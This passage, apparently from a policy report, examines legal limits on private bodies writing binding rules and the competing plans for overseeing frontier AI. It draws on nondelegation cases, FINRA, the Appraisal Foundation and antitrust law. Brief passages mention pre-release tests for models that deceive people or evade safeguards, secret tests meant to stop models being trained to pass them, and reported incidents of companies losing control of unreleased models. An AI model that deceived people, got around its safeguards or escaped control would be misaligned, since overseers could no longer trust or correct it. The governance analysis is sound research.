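| Audit board; SEC | Must approve and may rewrite | SEC | Audit board with approval, or the SEC | SEC | SEC | SEC |

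## Is it lawful to let a private body write binding rules?

American courts let a private body draft binding rules if a public agency decides whether those rules take effect. The Foundation doesn't fit this test well, because no official has to approve a change to USPAP. No court appears to have ruled on whether that arrangement is lawful. An AI standards body would also face antitrust law, which limits what competing companies may agree to, even for the sake of safety.

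### Two coal cases

The *private nondelegation doctrine* is a constitutional limit on giving government power to private parties. The Congressional Research Service's *The Private Nondelegation Doctrine* (2026) traces it to two Supreme Court decisions about coal.

The first case, *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936), concerned a federal law that let the largest coal producers negotiate wages and hours with the miners and made the results binding on smaller producers too. The Court struck down this arrangement, calling it "legislative delegation in its most obnoxious form" because it gave power to private people whose interests might conflict with those of their competitors. The Court held that this denied the smaller producers due process, the constitutional protection against arbitrary loss of liberty or property.

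Congress then amended the law so that boards of coal producers could propose minimum prices, but a federal commission could "approve, disapprove, or modify" them. The producers still had money at stake, but a public body now made the decision. The Court upheld this version in *Sunshine Anthracite Coal v. Adkins* (1940) because the boards were subordinate to the commission, which had "authority and surveillance" over them.

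### The horse-racing authority

The main modern test of the doctrine comes from horse racing. In 2020 Congress put a private non-profit, the Horseracing Integrity and Safety Authority ("the racing authority"), in charge of national rules on doping and racetrack safety. Four of its nine governors come from the industry. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) supervises the racing authority much as the SEC supervises FINRA, an arrangement Congress copied from the securities markets.

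The law copied that model only in part. No rule could take effect without the FTC's approval, a power the Subcommittee does not have over USPAP. But the FTC had to approve any rule consistent with the statute, and it could not rewrite a rule later. In November 2022 the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, held the law unconstitutional because the FTC lacked the "final word on the substance of the rules".

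Congress responded within weeks by giving the FTC power to "abrogate, add to, and modify" the racing authority's rules. The wording is almost identical to that of the SEC's power over FINRA, as the government told the Supreme Court in *Brief for the Federal Respondents* (Sauer, Shumate and colleagues, 2026). The law's opponents replied that a rule the FTC dislikes can stay in force while the FTC goes through the procedure for repealing it. But so far, all three appeals courts to consider the amended rule-making system have accepted it, according to *Off to the Races* (FBT Gibbons, 2026), a law firm's review of the litigation.

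The courts still disagree about whether the racing authority's enforcement powers are lawful. The authority can investigate trainers, search their premises, fine or suspend them, and sue them in federal court. A trainer can appeal a penalty to a judge at the FTC and then ask the FTC itself to review the case, but the penalty usually applies in the meantime.

The Fifth Circuit held in 2024 that this was unconstitutional because the FTC could act only after the racing authority had decided whom to investigate and charge. By then, a trainer might have settled to avoid further trouble. The Sixth Circuit upheld the same provisions, reasoning that the FTC could write rules restricting investigations or even require the racing authority to ask permission before each case.

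Texas, which had joined the challenge, argued that the FTC's review meant little in practice. According to Texas's figures, quoted by SCOTUSblog, the racing authority had issued more than 2,000 rulings on racetrack safety and taken more than 375 actions over drugs since July 2022, while an FTC judge had reviewed penalties in only 13 cases. The small number of reviews could mean that most trainers accepted the decisions as fair, or that an appeal costs more than a short suspension.

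Sauer and colleagues answered with the example of a racing authority that watches a video of a race and penalises a jockey for using the riding crop too often. The FTC can watch the same video and decide afresh, so the private decision is in effect a recommendation. This argument works for a crop violation, where the evidence is a few minutes of video, but less well for a search of a stable, which the FTC cannot undo.

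### What the Supreme Court said in 2025

In June 2025 the Supreme Court decided *FCC v. Consumers' Research*, a case about telephone subsidies. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) makes telecommunications companies pay into a fund that supports affordable service. A private non-profit estimates how much the fund needs, and the FCC uses the estimates to set each company's contribution.

The Court upheld this arrangement. The FCC appoints the non-profit's board, approves its budget, can revise its estimates and sets the final rate. The challengers said that the FCC rubber-stamped the figures. The Court answered that it was lawful as long as the private body's proposals needed the agency's consent, "regardless of how freely given".

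An agency can therefore satisfy this part of the test without supervising well. If Congress let a federal agency approve or reject AI standards, the agency could approve every draft it received and the standards would probably still be lawful. Congress would have to require careful review separately, for instance by making the agency publish its reasons.

The Supreme Court sent the horse-racing cases back to the appeals courts to reconsider in light of this decision, and neither the Fifth nor the Sixth Circuit changed its mind. The Sixth upheld the law again in December 2025. It said the challengers had to show that the law could never operate lawfully, because they had attacked the whole statute. It left disputes over particular penalties for later. The Fifth struck down the enforcement provisions again on 11 June 2026, but suspended the ruling while the parties sought Supreme Court review.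 The government asked the Supreme Court to hear the Fifth Circuit case. According to the Congressional Research Service, the requests were still pending on 8 September.

Some scholars think the courts are using the wrong doctrine. One is Alexander Volokh, a law professor who wrote *The Myth of the Federal Private Nondelegation Doctrine*. He nevertheless urged the Supreme Court, on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy, to hear a challenge to the racing authority, which he called "an unaccountable agency". Doubts about the doctrine may therefore not protect a private regulator, because its opponents have other constitutional arguments.

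### Alpine Securities and private punishment

FINRA is much older than the racing authority and has a stronger overseer, but it has also lost a case over punishment. In 2022 a FINRA panel ordered Alpine Securities, a Utah brokerage, expelled for offences that included charging customers a $5,000 monthly account fee. While Alpine's internal appeal was pending, FINRA accused it of violating a cease-and-desist order and opened a fast-track case in which it could have expelled Alpine immediately.

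Expulsion from FINRA would effectively have put Alpine out of the securities business. Alpine could have appealed to the SEC, but it might have collapsed before the SEC decided. In *Alpine Securities v. FINRA* (2024), the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. barred FINRA from expelling the firm until the SEC had reviewed the decision or the deadline for seeking review had passed. The court found that Alpine would likely succeed in arguing that a private body could not impose such a penalty on its own.

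The ruling was preliminary and narrow. It let FINRA continue its case against Alpine and did not declare FINRA unconstitutional. One of the three judges would have stopped the proceedings altogether.

For AI, the safest design would leave punishment to a public agency, as appraisal law does. If Congress let a private body withdraw a developer's permission to sell a model, the withdrawal should at least not take effect until an agency had reviewed it. Because that delay could be dangerous if the model was already causing harm, Congress could also let the agency suspend the model in an emergency, so that a public official made the urgent decision.

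### Does the Foundation pass?

A court would first ask whether the Foundation is really private, regardless of its legal label. The Supreme Court has treated Amtrak, the passenger railway, as part of the government because Congress created it to serve public goals and the government controls its board. The Foundation also serves a public goal, but it is almost certainly private because appraisal associations created it and its trustees choose their own successors.

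If a court decided otherwise, the Foundation would face a different problem, because its trustees appoint the members of its two boards. The Constitution requires the president, a court or the head of a department to appoint "officers", who are people holding a continuing public position with significant federal authority.

The Foundation does not investigate or punish appraisers, so the disputes over enforcement in the racing and Alpine cases do not affect it. The legal difficulty is that the Subcommittee can monitor the Foundation's boards but cannot stop them from issuing rules. It therefore has little of the "authority" that the Court required in *Sunshine Anthracite* along with "surveillance".

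The Foundation can answer that it only publishes a text, and that public bodies made it law. This is a good answer for any edition of USPAP that officials could read before they adopted it. It is harder to apply to an edition that the Appraisal Standards Board wrote years later and that became binding without a new decision by the bank regulators.

#### The case that the original adoption is enough

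Congress tied the law to professional standards knowing that they change. Title XI refers to "generally accepted appraisal standards as evidenced by" the board's text. On a generous reading, the law requires appraisers to follow good professional practice, and USPAP is the best evidence of that practice. Laws often refer to outside facts that change, such as a price index or the customs of a trade, without giving lawmaking power to whoever influences those facts.

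The Supreme Court has also upheld a law that automatically adopted future texts. The statute in *United States v. Sharpnack* (1958) applied state criminal law on federal land inside each state, including crimes the state created after Congress passed the statute. The Court reasoned that Congress was deciding, on a continuing basis, to keep federal and local law the same. Congress could likewise defend Title XI as a continuing decision to keep banking law in line with professional practice, and it can amend Title XI if it dislikes the result.

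#### The case that each change needs a public decision

The future laws in *Sharpnack* came from elected state legislatures, whereas the Standards Board answers to trustees whom no public official appoints. Congress can overrule the Board by passing a new law, but it could have done the same to the coal producers in *Carter*, and the Court still struck down that arrangement.

The bank regulators would have to require a new edition of USPAP even if they all objected. That is hard to reconcile with *Consumers' Research*, where the private body's proposals had no effect until an agency accepted them.

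The Qualifications Board's criteria raise the fairness problem from *Carter* more directly than USPAP does, because established appraisers help decide how much training and experience is required of newcomers, who may become their competitors. But states usually have to change their own rules before new criteria apply to candidates, as Nebraska did in 2025, so the Foundation can point to a public decision. A state that refuses, however, risks losing federal recognition of its appraisers' credentials.

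#### The closest decided case

The nearest precedent concerns actuaries, who calculate insurance risks. Many states pay private insurers to run Medicaid, the public health programme for people on low incomes. A 2002 federal rule required an actuary to certify these payments under standards written by the Actuarial Standards Board, a private body. In 2015 the board issued a new standard requiring the payments to cover the insurers' taxes and fees. Several states then had to pay more because of a private standard that did not exist when the federal agency made its rule.

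The states sued, and the Fifth Circuit upheld the rule in *Texas v. Rettig* (2021), mainly because the federal health department kept final approval of each state's contract with its insurers. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2022, but Justice Samuel Alito, joined by two colleagues, wrote that it raised an important constitutional question. He objected that a private group had made what was essentially a legislative decision.

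USPAP is harder to defend on that reasoning. Bank regulators do not approve individual mortgages before lenders make them, and they cannot excuse a lender from USPAP on a transaction that requires an appraisal. An appraiser who lost a licence for breaking a newly written rule would therefore have a serious argument that the rule was not lawfully binding. Judges might still hesitate to disrupt an arrangement that lenders have relied on since the early 1990s. As a compromise, they could read the federal rules as referring only to an edition that regulators had adopted, and regulators could then adopt the current edition by name.

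Congress could avoid this dispute in an AI law by making each new edition of a standard binding on developers only after a named federal agency approves it, and by letting the agency reject or change it on policy grounds. The power to act on policy grounds matters because the Fifth Circuit decided in 2022 that the power to check only whether a rule fits the statute was not enough. AI methods change fast, so repeated approvals would be a burden, but Congress could give the agency a short deadline. It could also let developers comply in some other way, as the EU does, which would give the private standard less power over them.

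State AI laws would face additional tests under state constitutions. In 1997, for example, the Texas Supreme Court struck down the powers of a private foundation that taxed cotton growers to pay for killing boll weevils. The court considered eight factors, including whether the state could review the foundation's actions, whether the growers had a fair say and whether the foundation had a financial interest in its decisions.

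### When competitors write the standard

A private standard that nobody has to follow raises no nondelegation problem, but it can still break antitrust law. The Sherman Act of 1890 bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts condemn some agreements, such as price-fixing among competitors, without considering any benefits, but they usually judge joint standard-setting by weighing its benefits against the harm to competition.

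*Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988) shows how companies can abuse a safety standard. A private fire-safety association wrote an electrical code that many states and cities adopted. Makers of steel conduit, the pipe that protects wiring in buildings, feared that the next edition would approve plastic conduit. They recruited 230 people to join the association and vote against the proposal at the annual meeting, where it failed by four votes. The Supreme Court held that the association's influence on public law did not protect Allied Tube, one of the steel conduit makers, from an antitrust suit.

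The steel companies said plastic pipes were dangerous in a fire, and some of them may have believed it. A large AI developer could have sincere safety concerns about how a rival releases its models and also profit from a standard that forbade that method. An AI standards law could reduce this risk by limiting the developers' share of votes and requiring the standards body to publish its evidence.

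Safety is also a weak defence for an agreement not to compete. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers had agreed not to bid against each other on price, arguing that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court refused to consider whether competition was bad for safety, because Congress had already decided in favour of competition. An agreement among AI companies on how to test a model for dangerous abilities would therefore be much easier to defend than an agreement to delay their next models.

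In 2004, Congress limited the antitrust damages that standards bodies can face. If a body follows an open and balanced process and notifies the antitrust authorities of its work, a successful plaintiff can recover only actual damages from it, instead of the usual three times that amount. The protection does not extend to the companies that take part, which have the most to lose in an AI case.

### What counts as state supervision

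States can shield private conduct from antitrust law, but only if they supervise it. Dentists made up most of North Carolina's dental board. When beauty salons and others began whitening teeth for less than dentists charged, the board sent at least 47 letters telling them or their suppliers to stop. The FTC sued the board.

In *North Carolina State Board of Dental Examiners v. FTC* (2015), the Supreme Court held that a state board controlled by people active in the market it regulates is immune from federal antitrust law only if the state actively supervises it. It is not enough that the state could step in. The supervisor must review the substance of a decision as well as the procedure, have the power to veto or change it, and not be active in the same market.

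This problem has already come up in appraisal. In 2017 the FTC accused the Louisiana Real Estate Appraisers Board, most of whose members were appraisers, of effectively fixing the fees that management companies paid for appraisals. The board replied that Dodd-Frank required "customary and reasonable" fees. After the FTC sued, Louisiana's governor ordered closer supervision of the board, but the FTC found that the earlier supervision had been inadequate. The board settled in 2021 and agreed to stop.

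A supervisor with only the Subcommittee's powers would fail the *North Carolina* test, because it could not veto anything. A state that let AI developers control a standards body would need an official who read each significant decision and could reject it. That official would also need enough technical help to judge the substance of the decisions, or might end up checking only the paperwork. The test does not govern federal laws, since Congress can write an antitrust exemption. Any exemption Congress wants should be explicit, because courts are reluctant to infer one from silence.

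### The suit over slowing down

On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued the AI developers Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. According to the Associated Press, they alleged that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown in AI development. Such an agreement could harm subscribers if it left them paying the same price for weaker models.

The plaintiffs' main difficulty will be showing that there was an agreement. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), the Supreme Court held that a complaint must contain facts suggesting that competitors actually agreed, not just that they behaved alike. Several executives can each say in public that AI is moving too fast because each believes it. Private messages about release dates would be much stronger evidence.

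Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver so that companies could discuss safety. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had said that safety work need not wait for one. In November the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, published answers from antitrust experts on the subject. Most opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

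Guidance would help companies with ordinary safety work, such as sharing test methods or warning each other about a dangerous flaw. The Justice Department can already tell companies in advance whether it intends to challenge a plan. But its answer does not bind private plaintiffs, such as the subscribers who filed the September suit. Only Congress can give companies reliable protection from such suits.

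The experts' caution is still reasonable, because a broad exemption could protect companies that used safety as a reason to hold back better products or keep out smaller rivals. The Defense Production Act is a narrower model. It gives companies a defence against antitrust claims for carrying out voluntary agreements that the government sponsors for national defence, which includes some emergencies. The attorney general must first find that no agreement less harmful to competition would reasonably achieve the purpose, and a government official chairs the meetings. The government used this procedure during the COVID-19 pandemic to coordinate medical supplies. A similar exemption for AI could cover shared tests and safeguards but leave prices and release dates to each company.

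## Who would oversee the standards body proposed by the AI companies?

The body may have no government overseer. In September 2026, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were planning a private standards body for frontier AI without government oversight, although the proposal they started from had called for a federal overseer. In October, a White House plan left room for an industry body of this kind, but no law would make developers follow its standards.

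### The proposal of July 2026

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, published the original proposal on 14 July 2026 in an essay, *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. It called for the United States to set up a Standards Body modelled on FINRA, the industry-funded regulator of stockbrokers that the SEC oversees. Industry would provide most of the money, because the body would need to hire leading researchers and pay for large-scale tests. The board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers, who publish their models for others to download and modify. Hassabis told Axios that independent members should hold a majority, alongside members from industry and government (*Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*).

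The Standards Body would choose benchmarks, or standard tests of ability. Any model that scored above certain thresholds would count as "Frontier-class", regardless of its country of origin or whether it was open or closed. Less capable models, such as those from start-ups and universities, would be exempt. The body would update the benchmarks as models improved.

At first, developers would voluntarily share each frontier model up to 30 days before release. Testers would look for dangerous abilities in fields such as cybersecurity and biology, and for signs that the model deceives people or tries to get around its safeguards. Developers would help design the early tests, but the body would later write its own and keep them secret so nobody could train a model to pass them. Once the process had proved "effective and robust", a frontier model would have to pass the tests before its developer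 could deploy it in the United States.

"Up to 30 days" is a maximum, so a company that handed over a model three days before release would still comply with the proposal as written. *A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026) described the period as at least 30 days, which would be a much stricter rule.

Hassabis called the body "federally overseen" but did not name the agency or describe its powers. An AI overseer might have all of the SEC's powers over FINRA or none of them. Someone would also have to decide when the voluntary tests were good enough to become mandatory, and hear appeals from developers whose models had failed. Hassabis suggested that the body could coordinate a slowdown among the leading developers. If no public agency had the final say on a slowdown, competitors would be agreeing among themselves to delay their products, which is close to what the chatbot subscribers alleged in their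 antitrust suit.

### How the federal overseer dropped out

The companies had a reason to want a regulator. In June the government had used export controls against Anthropic, which temporarily disabled its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. Anthropic then spent two and a half weeks negotiating their release with no established procedure, according to Axios. OpenAI, hoping to avoid the same treatment, agreed to release GPT-5.6 only to partners the government had vetted.

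Three days after Hassabis published his essay, Bloomberg reported that the White House was considering a similar plan, which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop (republished in Claims Journal as *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models*, 2026). Under the plan, an independent AI regulator would report to the SEC. AI companies would help set the standards, along with Wall Street firms worried about cyberattacks. It was unclear how the regulator would be funded, what tests it would require or what the SEC would do.

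The SEC knows how to supervise a private regulator, but it has no particular expertise in AI, and its power over FINRA comes from securities law. Congress has also passed laws giving FERC and the FTC comparable roles for the electricity grid and horse racing, so Kahn overstated the SEC's special position in writing that it is the only federal agency with explicit legal authority to delegate powers to self-regulatory organisations and oversee them. Congress would probably have to pass another law before the SEC could approve binding rules for AI models.

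The administration tried an executive order instead. The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls* reported in August that officials had circulated a draft calling for a self-regulatory organisation for companies that build the most advanced models. Accounts of why it stalled differ. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reported that the draft had not won enough support inside the administration. *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织* (Li [李]), a Chinese-language account of The Information's reporting, blamed public opposition from Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. Both explanations could be true. An order could not have fully reproduced the FINRA arrangement anyway, because a president generally needs authority from Congress to make private companies obey a private body's rules.

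According to Li, the White House then told Google, Anthropic and OpenAI to agree on standards among themselves before the government went further. The three were already in contact. The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* reported that their talks began before Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, publicly called on AI companies in September to coordinate on testing and auditing. Digital Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reported that OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working with the other two on a body based on Hassabis's idea.

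Nine days later, the plan had a tentative name, the Standards Authority for Frontier AI ("the Standards Authority"), but no federal overseer. The companies hoped to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*.

### What the Standards Authority would do

The Standards Authority would support outside testing of models before release and set rules for reporting safety incidents, according to Li. It would also accredit independent auditors and spell out how companies should carry out their existing safety promises. Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft already had a joint safety organisation, the Frontier Model Forum, but the new one would be more directly involved in evaluation.

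The working group had not decided whether the Standards Authority should test models itself. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation already tests models, but some members of the group doubted that it had the resources for increasingly complex work. The center also lacked stable leadership. Kahn reported that its director had resigned in July after about three months.

The group was discussing possible leaders from both political parties, including Sriram Krishnan, who had advised the Trump administration on AI; Arati Prabhakar, who ran the White House science office under President Biden; and former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice. For scientific adviser, it was considering Beth Barnes, who founded the AI testing organisation METR, and Paul Christiano, whom Li described as a board member of the OpenAI Foundation and an adviser to the Commerce Department's centre.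 The group had not yet approached everyone on the list.

Well-known overseers would help the Standards Authority look independent, but the rules for choosing their successors would matter for longer. Until 2023, sponsors of the Appraisal Foundation could buy the right to appoint trustees. Strict conflict-of-interest rules would exclude many of the best-qualified candidates, because few people understand frontier models well without having worked for a developer, a government or an organisation that depends on one of them. If the rules were weak, the public would be unsure whose interests the overseers served.

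In late September, Stan noted that the reports did not describe any enforcement powers. Without a statute, the Standards Authority could publish a member's failings or expel the member, but it could not keep a model off the market.

### The accord and the new task force

On 29 September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary safety commitments (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). "Super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred name for AI in general. According to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*, the companies agreed to four layers of oversight, including internal and external audits and scrutiny by their own boards, and the White House was considering giving the accord legal force. Basu (2026) summed up part of the terms as "police yourselves" in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns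 day of accelerating ambition*.

The accord gives the companies another reason to write a common standard, because outside auditors need criteria to audit against. If each of the six companies supplies its own criteria, a clean audit report could mean something different for each company.

On 4 October Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a new Super Intelligence Force. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reported that it would consult AI companies, consumers, public interest groups, religious organisations and operators of critical infrastructure. Daws (2026) reported in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* that, under the White House plan, Clayton may permit industry leaders to set up a self-regulatory organisation for safety and security standards. Clayton supervised one such organisation, FINRA,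 when he chaired the SEC from 2017 to 2020.

That organisation could turn out to be the Standards Authority. Clayton's permission would not by itself give him oversight of it. He could attach conditions, such as a seat for a federal observer or a right to see drafts. But companies don't need his permission to write standards that nobody has to follow, so threatening to withdraw it would have limited effect. His approval would also not protect them from private antitrust suits.

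### Who else could be in charge?

Axios' *Behind the Curtain* compared the three chief executives' positions in July. They all wanted outsiders to examine frontier models before release, but they disagreed about who should make the final decision. Amodei favoured a federal agency like the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft and can ground them. The agency could block model releases from the day it began work, with no voluntary period. Sam Altman of OpenAI preferred an international forum led by the United States, similar to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. The forum would certify countries, companies and standards, and countries and companies that failed to comply could lose access to frontier models and markets.

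An agency like the one Amodei proposed would make a public official answerable for each refusal, but it would also expose developers to political pressure. In *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, Gadinis (2026) argued for independent standard-setting and auditing instead of a regulator under White House control. This argument resembles Bunton's defence of the Appraisal Foundation, and it gained some support in June, when officials restricted two companies' models without settled rules. But a statute that specified what the agency must test and how quickly it must decide would address much of the objection.

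Amodei's agency could also work alongside the Standards Authority, which could write the test methods while the agency decided whether to adopt them, much as FERC does with NERC's reliability standards. Anthropic's part in the private plan therefore does not mean Amodei has given up on a public one.

#### Keeping industry money away from the rules

The most detailed alternative comes from *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, which two former government AI officials and a technology policy specialist wrote for the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy accepted that a FINRA-style body reporting to the SEC could be reasonable, but objected to one organisation taking the companies' money and using it for everything. They compared this to the credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis, which took fees from the issuers whose securities they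 rated.

They would split the work into three parts with separate funding:

- Neutral, non-industry money would pay for the specifications, which define what "safe" and "tested" mean.
- AI companies would pay for shared testing tools, perhaps through MLCommons, an engineering consortium that runs AI benchmarks.
- Public-interest institutions would run the evaluations. RAND, a research organisation with experience of classified work, could work with a civil liberties group such as the Center for Democracy & Technology.

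Nguyen and colleagues also saw that companies have power over testers through access as well as money. At present, a developer decides who may examine a model and usually requires a confidentiality agreement for each release. Their plan would tie several years of funding to guaranteed access, including access to models the company uses internally and has not released. A company could then not quietly withdraw either the funding or the access while continuing to provide the other.

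Nguyen and colleagues did not identify who would supply the neutral money. Congress could appropriate it, but an annual vote would give politicians influence over the body. A compulsory fee like the one that supports the accounting board would be steadier, and no company could threaten to stop paying it. The money would still come from AI companies, though, and Nguyen and colleagues wanted "no dollar generated by an AI company" to influence the standards. That condition is probably too strict, because a fee set by law and collected by a public agency gives a company much less influence than a donation it can cancel.

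#### The coalition letter

On 16 September, the day after OpenAI's announcement, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation and its allies wrote to the leaders of the Senate, asking for a law that would empower "the government, not AI companies" to set binding safety standards (ARI, 2026). The signatories, 20 organisations and five individuals, ranged from Consumer Reports and Public Citizen to the conservative Institute for Family Studies. They argued that companies had not been fully open about incidents in which they lost control of unreleased models, and that voluntary transparency would reveal only what companies allowed.

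The letter also demanded mandatory independent audits and asked Congress to set a minimum that states could exceed. It did not explicitly rule out private drafting of the standards. Some of the signatories might accept a law under which companies proposed standards and an agency approved or rewrote them. A law that gave the agency only the Subcommittee's power to monitor and comment would not satisfy the signatories, because the private body would still be setting the standard.

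| Plan | Who would set the standards | Public overseer | When they would bind developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hassabis, July | Industry-funded Standards Body | Federal, agency not named | After a voluntary period |
| Treasury plan, July | Independent regulator, with industry input | SEC | Unclear |
| Standards Authority, September | Body founded by three developers | None planned | No enforcement powers described |
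| Amodei's agency | Federal agency | The agency itself | From the start |
| Nguyen and colleagues | Body funded by non-industry money | SEC acceptable | After careful, provisional early evaluations |
| ARI and allies, September | Government | Government | As soon as the law allows |

### Four objections and their replies

Critics fear that the rules will protect the largest AI companies from competition, Axios reported, because Google, OpenAI and Anthropic already have the lawyers, security teams and government contacts to handle a complicated certification process. FINRA's record adds to the worry. Kahn reports that Brad Bennett, FINRA's former enforcement chief, said its fines were so low that some large brokerages found it cheaper to pay them than to comply. In the first year after FINRA gained the power to label high-risk brokerages "restricted", it labelled none, while a consulting firm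 counted at least 13 that it thought qualified. The firm is not neutral, because it advises lawyers in securities cases, but its possible bias does not easily explain why FINRA labelled no brokerages at all.

Hassabis proposes a board with an independent majority and, eventually, tests that developers have not seen. Nguyen and colleagues doubted that this would be enough, because FINRA's public governors already outnumber its industry governors and people still worry about its independence. The secret tests are the stronger part of Hassabis's proposal because they would make it harder for a company to prepare a model for testing, whoever sat on the board.

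Developers can't recall an open model once people have downloaded it, whereas a company that runs a closed model on its own computers can change or withdraw it when somebody finds a fault. Testing before release is therefore more important for open models, and a failed test does more damage to a developer whose approach depends on publishing them. Hassabis would give open-source developers a voice on the board and exempt models below the frontier, but a small start-up would lose that exemption if its models caught up with the leaders.

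The Standards Authority's first round of evaluations would probably leave out Meta and many open-source developers, according to Li, though it could cover them later if their models crossed the threshold. Some people in the industry worried that these developers would have no real part in writing the standards. If they joined only after their models qualified, three competitors would already have chosen the tests and the definition of a frontier model. The smaller coal producers in *Carter* had a similar grievance. Giving open-source developers votes from the beginning would help more than an exemption that could end as their models improved.

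Nguyen and colleagues warned that an organisation with early access to every leading company's models would be one of the world's most valuable targets for spies. Its findings could also be dangerous. A report explaining exactly how a model helps someone make a biological weapon would be useful to someone trying to build one. FINRA offers no guidance on these risks, because its examinations do not produce national security secrets.

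Hassabis would involve federal agencies and the national laboratories in the sensitive tests. Nguyen and colleagues proposed three levels of disclosure: public ratings, confidential findings for the developer, and classified details of dangerous abilities. A small group with security clearances would pass on intelligence about threats, but the government would not write the tests. Nguyen and colleagues feared that the body might otherwise effectively become a branch of the intelligence services, and that concern is stronger now that the director of national intelligence leads the task force. The disclosure levels would limit the damage from a leaked report but would not protect the models. To protect the models, testers could work on the developers' secure computers instead of collecting copies in one place.

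Governments in Brussels, London, Seoul and Tokyo would be reluctant to let an American body funded by American companies decide which models are safe. Hassabis presented his plan as a starting point for shared international standards. Kahn suggested that the size of the American market might make the standards influential abroad anyway, just as many countries rely on the US Food and Drug Administration's decisions about medicines. But market access would give the United States no leverage over a government that built a dangerous model for its own military.

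Passing an American test would not by itself satisfy the EU's AI Act. The EU and 21 national governments jointly appealed in late September for international supervision of the most advanced models, according to Stan. Nguyen and colleagues would reserve seats for allied governments and public interest groups from the start, and protect funding for tests in areas such as privacy. Seats would give allies a reason to trust the results, but each government would still want to decide what its own law requires.

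### The Foundation before it had a law

The Standards Authority's planned position resembles that of the Appraisal Foundation between 1987 and 1989. The Foundation was a private standard-setter, and no federal statute yet required anyone to follow its standards or any agency to oversee it. Its influence depended on whether appraisers, lenders and regulators thought its standards were good.

The Foundation already had USPAP when Congress wrote Title XI, so Congress had a text to consider. In September 2026 the three AI companies were still discussing what their organisation should do. They also have a more direct interest in the result than the appraisers did. Appraisers wrote rules for their own work, but the loans at risk belonged to the thrifts. The Standards Authority would be more like a group of large thrifts writing the rules for appraising their own collateral.

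A voluntary standard can gain some legal weight without action by Congress. If a model caused harm and the victim sued, a court could treat the Standards Authority's text as evidence of what a careful developer would have done. Business customers could require compliance in their contracts, and insurers could make it a condition of coverage. These uses would make the text more important without giving any public official the right to change it.

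In 1989 Congress named the Foundation in the statute but left its trustees in control of the boards, and the Subcommittee has had to work within that choice ever since. The Standards Authority's founders do not yet have a statute. If they ask Congress for legal force or an antitrust exemption, Congress can demand an overseer with approval power in return. Congress will have less bargaining power once auditors, customers and courts depend on the companies' standards.

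## Who would oversee private organisations that verify AI systems?

Under most of the proposals, a government agency would license private verifiers and could withdraw the licence of any that did poor work. The most detailed federal bill, the FRONTIER Act of July 2026, gives this job to the Commerce Department. The bill lets each developer choose its verifier, and critics expect developers to pick lenient ones.

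### Public goals and private tests

Gillian Hadfield, a professor of AI governance at Johns Hopkins University, developed the idea under the name "regulatory markets". As the Institute for Law & AI's *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* summarises it, AI developers would have to pay for oversight from private regulators. Governments would license these regulators and hold them accountable for safety. A government can normally withdraw a licence it has granted. Developers could choose which licensed regulator to use.

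*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposed a voluntary version. Government would authorise and oversee as many private bodies as it saw fit, and they would compete on cost, technical standards and methods of checking compliance. If a body was too lenient with developers, the government could presumably withdraw its authorisation. A developer that opted in and met a body's standards would be protected from tort claims (lawsuits over harm) when a customer misused its model. The protection would not extend to civil rights or consumer protection law.

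Ball wanted these bodies to examine whole companies instead of single models, partly because developers adjust their models almost every week. He also thought a private body could pass safety information between developers who might break antitrust law by exchanging it directly.

Fathom, a non-profit where Ball was a fellow, turned his idea into model legislation. A state would authorise the verifiers, who would develop the technical criteria, according to a description on file with the Minnesota House of Representatives. Certification would again be voluntary. Digital Watch's *Who Watches the Watchers* reports that a certified developer would get a *rebuttable presumption* that it had met a heightened standard of care.

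Suppose a criminal uses a certified model to break into a hospital's computers. Under Ball's scheme, the hospital generally could not recover its losses from the developer. Under Fathom's, it could sue, but the court would assume that the developer had taken proper care unless the hospital showed otherwise.

In appraisal, one private body writes a single standard, USPAP, and the states license the tens of thousands of people who apply it. In the AI schemes, each verifier would write and run its own tests, so a developer could look for a verifier with easier ones, an option appraisers don't have. But competition would also let the government close a bad verifier and send its clients to another, which the Subcommittee can't do with the Foundation.

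### From the June draft to the FRONTIER Act

On 4 June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026). The draft would have required verifiers to hold a licence, according to Digital Policy Alert's *House of Representatives members released discussion draft* (2026). Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that a safety group thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

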